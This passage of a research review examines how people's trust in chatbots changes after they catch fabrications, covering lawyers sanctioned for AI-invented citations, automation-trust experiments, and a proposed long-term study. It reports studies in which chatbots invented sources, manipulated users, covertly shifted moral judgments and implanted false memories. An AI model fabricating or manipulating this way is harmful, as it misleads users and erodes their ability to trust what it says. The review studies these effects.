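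A New York appeal known as *LeTennier* is a clearer example. According to *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, the defendant's side responded to a request for sanctions by citing more fake cases and calling the earlier ones citation or formatting errors. A later brief acknowledged "a serious error" but included still more fictitious cases. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after the lawyer knew of the problem. At the hearing, the lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court was not impressed.

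This flagged exposure was about as explicit as possible and carried a financial penalty, but it still didn't lead to reliable checking. The filings don't show whether the lawyer still trusted the AI, or doubted it and filed the citations anyway. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes judges in other courts imposing heavier sanctions because lighter ones had not deterred people.

Repeat offenders attract attention because they failed to learn. A lawyer who was caught once and has checked every citation since will not appear in the database again, and neither will one who gave up AI. To find out how often lawyers relapse, researchers would have to follow everyone first caught in a given year and check all their later filings, including those without errors.

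## Whether distrust spreads to other subjects, systems and people

No published experiment seems to show whether people who find that a chatbot has invented a legal case then trust its medical answers less. Few chatbot studies have measured trust in anything except the chatbot that failed, so most of the evidence comes from older research on gauges, aircraft and household devices. In that research, distrust often spread from a faulty part to working ones, but not always. In one experiment, a fault in one part raised trust in the others.

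### Separate parts or one system

Researchers who study automation distinguish two ways people react when one part of a system fails. With component-specific trust, people judge each part by its own record, so the failure doesn't change their trust in the other parts. With system-wide trust, the failure lowers their trust in every part.

*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009) compared trust in a whole system with trust in its separate parts. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), participants flew a simulated drone and watched two gauges for errors. Each gauge had an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and participants could follow or ignore its advice. An unreliable aid lowered their trust in the reliable one. *Using Multiple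 Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) used a similar task with 36 people and concluded that people combined their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability.

People who judge two aids by a single estimate of reliability trust the better one too little and the worse one too much. If one aid is always right and the other is right 75% of the time, for example, they would rate both at the average, 87.5%.

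With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half the system, but distrust still spread when later experiments used four gauges and then eight. In the version with eight, the faulty aid was right 70% of the time. The average across all eight would be about 96%, so people who judged the system by its average would have had little reason to worry. Participants may have given the failures more weight than an average does.

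Lee and Moray found component-specific trust in the 1990s in people running a simulated pasteurizing plant where one of three subsystems sometimes failed. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, point out that these experiments ran over several days, while most others gave beginners about an hour or less. Beginners may not have had time to learn which part was at fault. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust also put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which makes it harder to treat each part separately.

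Distrust can also spread when people only imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and randomly assigned about half of them to a version in which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. This group trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens less than those who imagined an uneventful flight. Distrust also spread in a second experiment, with 120 people, when a rental car's low-fuel light came on while the tank was almost full. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* reports another experiment with the oxygen masks, in which trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

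Some of this is reasonable, since one broken device may mean the airline neglects maintenance. The participants also had no other information about the devices and rated them all immediately after reading about the failure, which may have suggested that the researchers expected lower ratings.

### When a fault raises trust elsewhere

Lopez and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads less when the parts of a system seem like separate characters. They had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly for 12 rounds. In the next 48, it failed 40% of the time in the living room, and the assistant reported each failure.

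| Average trust, from 0 to 100 | One voice, before faults | One voice, after faults | Four voices, before faults | Four voices, after faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, only trust in the living room changed significantly. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose by about 19 points on average. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a fault in one room changed trust in the others, but it is the opposite of distrust spreading. The faulty room may have made the others look good by comparison. The students may also have been correcting trust ratings that were too low, since they had rated perfect automation below 50 out of 100. But the students with four voices had as much time to correct their ratings,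 and their trust in the other three rooms did not change significantly.

The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. As in several of the chatbot experiments, people's reported trust changed more clearly than their behavior.

### From an invented case to a health question

Suppose a user catches a chatbot inventing a legal case and then asks it whether two medicines are safe together. If trust is component-specific, the user will doubt the chatbot's legal answers but trust its health answers as much as before. If trust is system-wide, the user will doubt the health answers too, though perhaps less than the legal ones. The smart-home result allows a third outcome, in which the user trusts the health answers more than before because the chatbot seems to be bad at law in particular.

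It is less clear what counts as a component of a chatbot. A gauge is a visibly separate part, but a chatbot answers legal and medical questions in the same window and tone, so users have to decide for themselves which kinds of answers to judge separately. Some may separate law from health. Others may separate citations from explanations, and so doubt a medical reference but believe the advice next to it. Separating citations from explanations is probably more useful when the problem is invented citations, because chatbots also invent them in subjects other than law.

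In a 1996 study of another simulated plant, by Muir and Moray, distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems. This suggests that distrust might spread within a chatbot but not to a competitor. However, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists a 2021 attempt to replicate the study as failed.

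Distrust may spread beyond a single chatbot. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, trust in AI assistants in general fell after the debriefing, but the chatbot had been manipulating people, not just making mistakes.

How far distrust *should* spread depends on how closely the chatbot's accuracy in one subject is tied to its accuracy in another. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a chatbot is good, meaning right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is poor, meaning right 60% of the time. The user's trust is then

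0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

If the chatbot then gets a legal question wrong, the chance that it is good falls from 80% to about 33%, because a poor chatbot is eight times as likely as a good one to make such an error (40% versus 5%). Trust on legal questions falls to about 72%. Trust on health questions should also fall to about 72% if a chatbot that is poor at law is always poor at health, but should stay at 88% if the two are unrelated. If the user thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, trust on health questions should fall to about 80%.

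It is therefore reasonable for some distrust to spread to other subjects, and it could be a mistake if none did. But a chatbot's accuracy on one subject is far from a perfect guide to its accuracy on another. In the 2026 tests described earlier, Claude came first in one on factual recall and last in one on voting rules.

### How much people trust chatbots on different subjects

People don't start out trusting chatbots equally on every subject. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*, asking how much they trusted the accuracy of information from AI chatbots. Each person answered for two subjects chosen at random from six.

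| Subject | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health issues | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

These figures are probably higher than for the British public as a whole. The participants came from an online research panel, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in another 2026 survey that Enock and Margetts cite. People who used chatbots at least weekly were much more likely to trust them on all six subjects.

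The survey measured each person's trust only once and did not expose anyone to a fabricated claim, so it can't show whether an error in one subject changed trust in another. Only about 670 people rated each subject, so the two-point gap between law and health could easily be chance. Even a reliable gap wouldn't show whether distrust had spread. If news stories about invented court cases had lowered trust by 20 points in both subjects, the gap would be the same as if the stories had never appeared. The low figure for relationships needn't come from errors either, because many people may not want a machine's opinion of their marriage.

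To measure spillover, researchers have to show a randomly chosen group an error in one subject, then compare that group's trust in the AI on a second subject with everyone else's. Dhuliawala and colleagues ran the closest test, using math and trivia questions. Bets fell on both kinds of question, but only a little over half as much on the kind without errors. This fits neither account fully, since people distinguished between the subjects but still trusted the AI less on the one without errors.

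Math and trivia appear to be the only pair of subjects tested in this way. The cybersecurity study by Lit and colleagues covered several topics, but every participant received some bad advice, so it had no comparison group. Other pairs that matter in everyday use, such as law and health, news and medicine, or code and history, remain untested. The effect could also depend on which subject the error is in. For example, a false claim about a drug might make people doubt a chatbot's film trivia, while a mistake about a film might not affect their trust in its medical advice.

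### Errors in one's own field

Many people have noticed that a chatbot seems impressive on every subject except the one they know well, and a common claim is that they still believe it on other subjects after catching its errors in their own. The novelist Michael Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, referring to newspaper readers who find an article about their own profession full of mistakes and then believe the next article.

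The first half of the claim has some support. In the cybersecurity study, people noticed bad advice mostly when they already knew something about the topic, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had the right answer were harder to talk out of it when they were confident. No chatbot experiment seems to have tested the second half, that catching an error leaves trust in other fields unchanged.

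Users differ in how far they trust ChatGPT on unfamiliar subjects. The solicitor whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed checked nearly everything but would accept ChatGPT's answers on unfamiliar material, which fits the claim. A respondent in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, by contrast, would "never trust ChatGPT" with important, complex questions, least of all on subjects they knew nothing about. Neither remark shows how catching an error changed the person's trust, because both people may have felt the same way beforehand.

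People may also use what they can check to judge what they can't. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves in which trust carried over between stages of a task when people could evaluate only some of the stages. If chatbot users do the same, an error in their own field would lower their trust in answers about other fields.

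Continuing to trust a chatbot on other subjects after catching an error can be reasonable, because experts tend to ask harder questions about their own field. A pharmacist who catches a mistake about a rare drug interaction may be right to trust the same chatbot on how to boil an egg. Trusting it as much on an obscure point of tax law would be a mistake, because the chatbot may be just as unreliable there and the pharmacist is less able to notice errors.

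A fairly simple experiment could test whether distrust spreads from one subject to another. Researchers could give pharmacists sets of chatbot answers about medicines, plant an error in half of the sets at random, and then ask everyone to judge true and false answers about tax. If the pharmacists who caught the error accepted as many tax answers as the others, their distrust would not have spread to tax.

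### When a human adviser needs correcting

Distrust can also pass between a chatbot and the people who work with it. Kim and colleagues studied this in an experiment where 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser in a simulated chat. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed it. The adviser then discovered the problem by checking a rule book, by consulting an AI assistant, or through an automatic alert from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

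The mistake still damaged trust in the adviser. Without AI, general trust averaged 63.9 out of 100 when the adviser made a mistake, compared with 84.6 when there was none. People were also less willing to use the adviser again.

| Willingness to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7 | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| Adviser consulted the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
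| AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

The loss looks smaller with AI, but the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant. With roughly 25 people in each of the six groups, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Ratings of the AI did not rise significantly after it caught the mistake, nor did they fall. Ratings of the adviser and AI as a team fell on two of three questions. Distrust therefore spread to the team but not to the AI, which fits a component-specific account better than a system-wide one. People could easily tell the adviser from the AI, since one was a person and the other was software.

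However, the AI was never wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a professional passes on a chatbot's fabrication. A patient who learns that a doctor's advice came from an invented study might blame the chatbot, the doctor or both. Kim and colleagues' participants held the human responsible for missing an error even though it did no harm, so the patient would probably blame the doctor at least partly. This is a guess, because the error in that case was the human's own.

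### Who people blame for misreported news

News organizations worry that they will be blamed for errors they didn't make. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sources, such as a missing or incorrect attribution. The assistants have changed since then, but the sourcing errors show how an outlet can become associated with an assistant's mistake. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical segment on Radio France and linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, according to Ponsford (2025),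 in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*. A reader who found the answer strange might have blamed either outlet.

Ponsford also describes a BBC survey of 2,000 British adults about such errors. 36% said AI companies should ensure that answers are accurate, 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules, and 23% said news providers should be responsible for content under their name, even when the AI caused the error. Separately, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The gap between 23% and 35% may come partly from the wording, because people tend to agree with survey statements.

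The BBC concluded that an error in an AI summary can reduce confidence in the outlet named beside it. That is plausible, but the percentages measure opinions about who ought to be responsible, not confidence in the outlet. Someone can hold the BBC responsible for policing the use of its name without trusting its journalism less. The BBC and the EBU also want regulators to act against AI companies, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

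Broad trends also don't show whether distrust of chatbots spreads to news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites figures from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism showing that trust in news has fallen to 37%, the lowest since 2015, while the share of people using chatbots for news has grown to 10%. The two changes could have unrelated causes. With so few people getting news from chatbots, chatbot errors are unlikely to explain much of the fall, although many more people see AI summaries in search results.

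Trust may also pass from the outlet to the chatbot. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports a survey suggesting that the credibility of AI answers depends on the publishers they cite. If so, people could more easily believe a distorted answer that cites a respected outlet, and the outlet would risk losing more trust when they learn of the error. Researchers could measure this loss by showing two groups the same distorted answer, with the BBC's name for only one group, then revealing the error and asking both groups how much they trust the BBC.

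## How long the change lasts

Nobody seems to have measured how long people distrust a chatbot after learning that it fabricated something. Searches of arXiv, where much AI research first appears, turn up no randomized study that exposed people to fabricated claims and measured their trust again days or weeks later, though a journal may have published one. The nearest evidence comes from ratings of a coding assistant over ten days, an experiment with four simulated weeks, and follow-ups that measured memories or opinions instead of trust.

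Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories can't show how long the extra trust in AI would have lasted without a correction, partly for ethical reasons. They have added a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 people. As before, everyone who heard the case for a theory had to go through a correction before leaving. This protects participants, but it means they are corrected within minutes of exposure.

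### Ratings over days and months

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students in California. They rated their trust in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a chat window, before a lecture about it, at the end of the lecture, and after a ten-day project. For the project, they used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

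Students' average trust in Copilot rose over the study, even though they gave its wrong suggestions as one of their main reasons for trusting it less. They seem to have found it more useful than they had expected, but after the project they stressed that it needs a competent programmer to check or correct its work.

The delays in this study were real, but every student used Copilot, so there was no comparison group that encountered fewer errors. About half had never used it before, and the lecture demonstrated its best features, which may account for much of the rise in trust. The last rating followed ten days of mixed good and bad suggestions, so it can't show how long any one bad suggestion affected a student's trust.

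A longer study is even harder to interpret. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first survey to 22 of 23 in the third. This may not reflect growing reliance, because people joined and left between surveys, and those who had lost enthusiasm for AI may have been less inclined to respond again. The study did not assign anyone to encounter errors, had no control group and did not test whether the changes could be due to chance.

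Trust may also decline slowly. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, some respondents who already knew that chatbots hallucinate recalled past errors and described losing trust over time rather than all at once. If that is common, an experiment with a single fabricated claim would miss much of the effect of long use.

### Four simulated weeks with a robot

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day, participants chose between a trip into the jungle and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked well until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row, and by the end 58% of the imaginary cats had died.

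| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The failures lowered trust in the robot by 4.4 points, but the study ended there, so nobody knows whether trust would have recovered after a fifth week without failures. The number of checks rose only slightly, probably in part because the fourth week included days before anyone could have known about the failures.

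The start of the experiment is more informative about recovery. Before the trip, some participants watched a video of the robot preparing food properly, and others watched it fail. Trust averaged 6.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second, a gap of 3 points. After one simulated week in which the robot worked, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. Two simulated weeks later, the gap was still 0.9 points. Good performance therefore quickly removed most, but not all, of the effect of an early failure.

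Chatbot users might regain trust more slowly or more quickly than the participants did. The participants had to keep using the robot, so they kept seeing it work, while someone who distrusts a chatbot can switch to another one. The participants also didn't have actual weeks to forget the failure. And they could clearly tell that the robot had worked when the cat was fed, but a plausible answer from a chatbot may be another fabrication.

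### False memories and opinions after a week or two

There is better evidence that what a chatbot tells people can have a lasting effect on them. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and randomly divided them into four groups. One group answered questions from an AI chatbot posing as a police interviewer. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One was about a security camera at the place where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. When people accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed and elaborated on it.

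Everyone then took a memory test, and took it again a week later.

| False memories, out of five | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| AI chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The false memories that the AI chatbot caused did not fade. However, the group without an interview made more mistakes as time passed, so the difference between the two groups shrank by about a third, from 1.28 to 0.82. Without that group, the chatbot's effect would have seemed to last in full. A follow-up study of trust needs a control group for the same reason.

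These results are about memory and don't show how much people trusted the police chatbot. A person could lose all trust in it and still remember a car that never existed.

Changes in opinion can last too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their minds. Forty-seven of them came back 14–16 days later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 out of 9 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and was 6.81 two weeks later.

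It is safer to conclude that the change lasted the two weeks than that it grew, although the researchers describe it as growing. The further fall of 0.17 points was not significant, and ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot fell by the same amount. The study's closest measure of trust was participants' ratings of how likable and convincing each chatbot was, which they gave only right after talking with it.

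Neither experiment shows whether people stay better at judging what is true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) examined this over a month with 67 people, who sorted real news from fake. In each session, they judged some items alone, judged them again after discussing them with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items without help. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose by 21% on average.

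By the fourth week, participants' accuracy on the new items that followed the AI's help had fallen by 15.3%, which suggests they had come to depend on the AI. But their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better guide to what they retained between sessions, and it did not change significantly. They seem to have learned little over the month, but the evidence that it harmed their judgment is weak. The researchers had removed the items that the AI got wrong, so the study doesn't show whether catching a chatbot's errors would teach people more.

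### Why distrust might fade

The simplest explanation for why the change fades is that people forget. Someone who finds an invented citation may remember months later only that chatbots sometimes make mistakes, which they already knew before they found it.

Good answers also raise trust again, and so do fabrications that the user mistakes for good answers. Jones and colleagues found that feedback changed reliance within a single session, but everyday use continues for months. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, found that in about 20% of comments on a hallucination, people said their future trust would depend on how the AI performed. In 14%, they said they believed it could improve. Another 18% expressed a complete or future loss of trust. These were predictions, and people may have acted differently later.

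A third reason is the release of new versions. Chatbots became much better at factual recall between late 2025 and late 2026, so an error from late 2025 is a poor guide to how accurate the best ones are now. Someone who hears about a new version may sensibly give old errors less weight, although a new version number is not itself evidence of accuracy.

Some of the recovery in trust that a study found might not be real, because participants probably feel the most pressure to give the expected answer right after a correction. If that pressure has gone two weeks later, their trust ratings will rise even if nobody's opinion has changed.

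### Why distrust might last

Distrust can last because people who avoid a chatbot don't see its later answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people learned whether a chatbot's answer was right and then rated their intention to use it again. The average rating was 3.58 after a correct answer and 1.76 after a wrong one, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. The topic made no significant difference, nor did the type of indicator the chatbot used to show how factual its answer was.

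Suppose a user trusts a chatbot at 95% and then catches an error. In the model of trust as a running estimate, 19 correct answers bring trust back to 95%. If the user asks ten questions a week and can see that the answers are right, trust will recover in about two weeks. If the user cuts back to one question a week, recovery will take more than four months, and if the user quits, trust will never recover. The calculation leaves out forgetting, but it shows that the same error can have a brief effect on one person and a lasting effect on another, even if their trust first fell by the same amount.

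Avoidance also makes mistaken distrust harder to correct than mistaken trust, because people who stop using a chatbot no longer see evidence that would change their minds. People who trust it too much keep using it and may catch another error.

How often this happens is unclear. People asked just after a disappointment probably overstate how much they will avoid chatbots. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, only 7% of people who had noticed false or misleading answers said they had stopped using ChatGPT, although the survey missed people who had quit long before. Avoiding AI completely is also difficult when AI answers appear in search results and employers build chatbots into office software.

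### The sleeper effect

Belief in a fabricated claim may return even if trust in the chatbot does not. For example, a user might dismiss a chatbot's claim that a herbal tea helps with high blood pressure after a pharmacist explains that the study it cited doesn't exist. Two months later, the user might remember reading that the tea helps, no longer connect this with the invented study, and half believe it. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect.

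The term "sleeper effect" comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield found that an army propaganda film had influenced soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They first thought that people forget an untrustworthy source while remembering its message. But in later experiments, people could still name the source. The revised explanation was that people remember both, but the link between them weakens, so the message comes to mind without the reason to doubt it.

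Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of results, with an average delay of 18 days before the first follow-up. Agreement with the message rose by 0.08 standard deviations both among people who had a reason to discount it and among people who had never seen it, so on average there was no sleeper effect in the strict sense. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is the main reason the discredited and credible messages became closer in influence over time.

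A true sleeper effect did appear when people were motivated and able to think about the message and learned of the reason to doubt it only afterward. Their agreement with the message rose over time by 0.25 standard deviations. A chatbot user is in much the same position if they ask about their own health, read the answer carefully and later find out that it was false.

But most of these experiments tested students, and in most of them the reason for doubt was an untrustworthy source. Researchers told people that the message itself was false in only some of the experiments, and that reason may be easier to remember. The typical group had 27 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably. Fewer than a quarter of the data sets included a measure of whether people remembered the reason for doubt, so the explanation has been tested less than the effect.

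More recent work on misinformation and advertising has mostly found similar results. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on fake news helped briefly but that partisan bias returned with time. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people found product claims from an advertisement less credible than those from a trustworthy product tester, but the source made much less difference at a later test.

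But forgetting the source doesn't always make a false claim more believable. In an experiment in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, people who couldn't remember where a statement came from tended to guess that it came from the untrustworthy source. If people think of chatbots as unreliable, they may similarly attribute a half-remembered fact to a chatbot and doubt it, even if they read it in an encyclopedia. That would protect them from some fabrications but also make them doubt some true information.

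People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. *The Trajectory of Truth* explains that this effect should grow with time if it happens because people forget the source, but shrink if it happens because a recent statement feels familiar or is easy to process. A chatbot that repeats a fabrication in several conversations could therefore strengthen a user's belief in it, but how that belief would change over the following months depends on which explanation is right.

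### A study that could settle the question

A good test would randomly assign people to three groups that use the same chatbot for ordinary questions. The first group would get only true answers. The second would get a few fabricated answers without being told, and the third would get the same fabrications but learn soon afterward that they were false. The fabrications would have to be harmless, such as a wrong opening date for a bridge, because the second group would believe them until the final debriefing.

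Everyone would rate their trust before the exposure, right after it, and again after 10, 30 and 90 days. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* used delays of 10 and 30 days to test how long a short lesson protects people. Its researchers chose these delays because earlier work had found no significant loss of protection after one week, while some scholars thought a loss could start to show after two. A single follow-up after a week, like the one on false memories, might come too early to detect any fading.

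At each follow-up, participants would also judge a new set of true and false answers, which would show whether they had become better at telling true answers from false ones or only more suspicious. With their permission, software would record how often they used the chatbot and checked its answers. Researchers could present the follow-ups as a separate study, as in about half of the sleeper-effect experiments, to reduce the pressure on participants to give the expected reply.

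The records of use would show who avoided the chatbot, but not whether avoiding it made their distrust last longer, since the most distrustful people would avoid it most. Researchers could test this by paying a random half of each group to keep asking the chatbot questions. If distrust faded faster in the paid half, continued use would be the likely reason.

The study would have to be large, because an effect that is easy to see on the first day may be small a month later. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, live warnings lowered ratings of the chatbot's reliability by almost 0.8 standard deviations. If three quarters of that faded, 0.2 would remain. The number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference of d standard deviations is about

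n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

The 1.960 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.842 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Share of a 0.8 loss that remains | Difference to detect (d) | People needed per group | Recruits per group if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 25 | 36 |
| Half | 0.4 | 99 | 141 |
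| A quarter | 0.2 | 393 | 561 |
| An eighth | 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,243 |

Three groups of 561 total 1,683 people, or 3,366 if dividing participants by payment makes it six groups of 561. With 30 people per group, researchers could easily find no significant difference after a month and wrongly conclude that trust had recovered.

Taking people's original trust into account would reduce these numbers. In the research Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed, measurements of the same people at two times correlated at 0.42 on average. If trust before and after the exposure were correlated as strongly, the 393 would fall to about 324.

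Assuming that 30% of participants will drop out is cautious. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), which used AI conversations to correct misconceptions, between 1% and 6% of each group had dropped out after 10 days and between 8% and 20% after two months. The difference in dropout between groups is more worrying than the total. After two months, 20% of the group that had talked with an AI about a neutral subject had dropped out, compared with 8% of the group that had read a textbook.

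If people who lost trust are more likely to drop out of a study, average trust will seem to recover more than it did, and recruiting more people won't correct this. Suppose that after learning of a fabrication, half of a group rate their trust at 3 out of 7 and half at 5, an average of 4. If 50% of the less trusting half drop out but only 10% of the others do, the average among those who remain will be about 4.3, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers should therefore pay people to answer the follow-ups whether or not they still use the chatbot, and try especially hard to reach those who have stopped.

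Finally, the chatbot may change during the study. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were collecting data for their newest experiment. Such a change is even more likely over three months. The control group would get the new model at the same time, so the comparison between groups would remain fair, but the study would measure trust across two models. Researchers could avoid this by downloading a model's weights and keeping them fixed. However, real users don't get a fixed model, so it would be worth giving some participants the update and telling only half of them about it.
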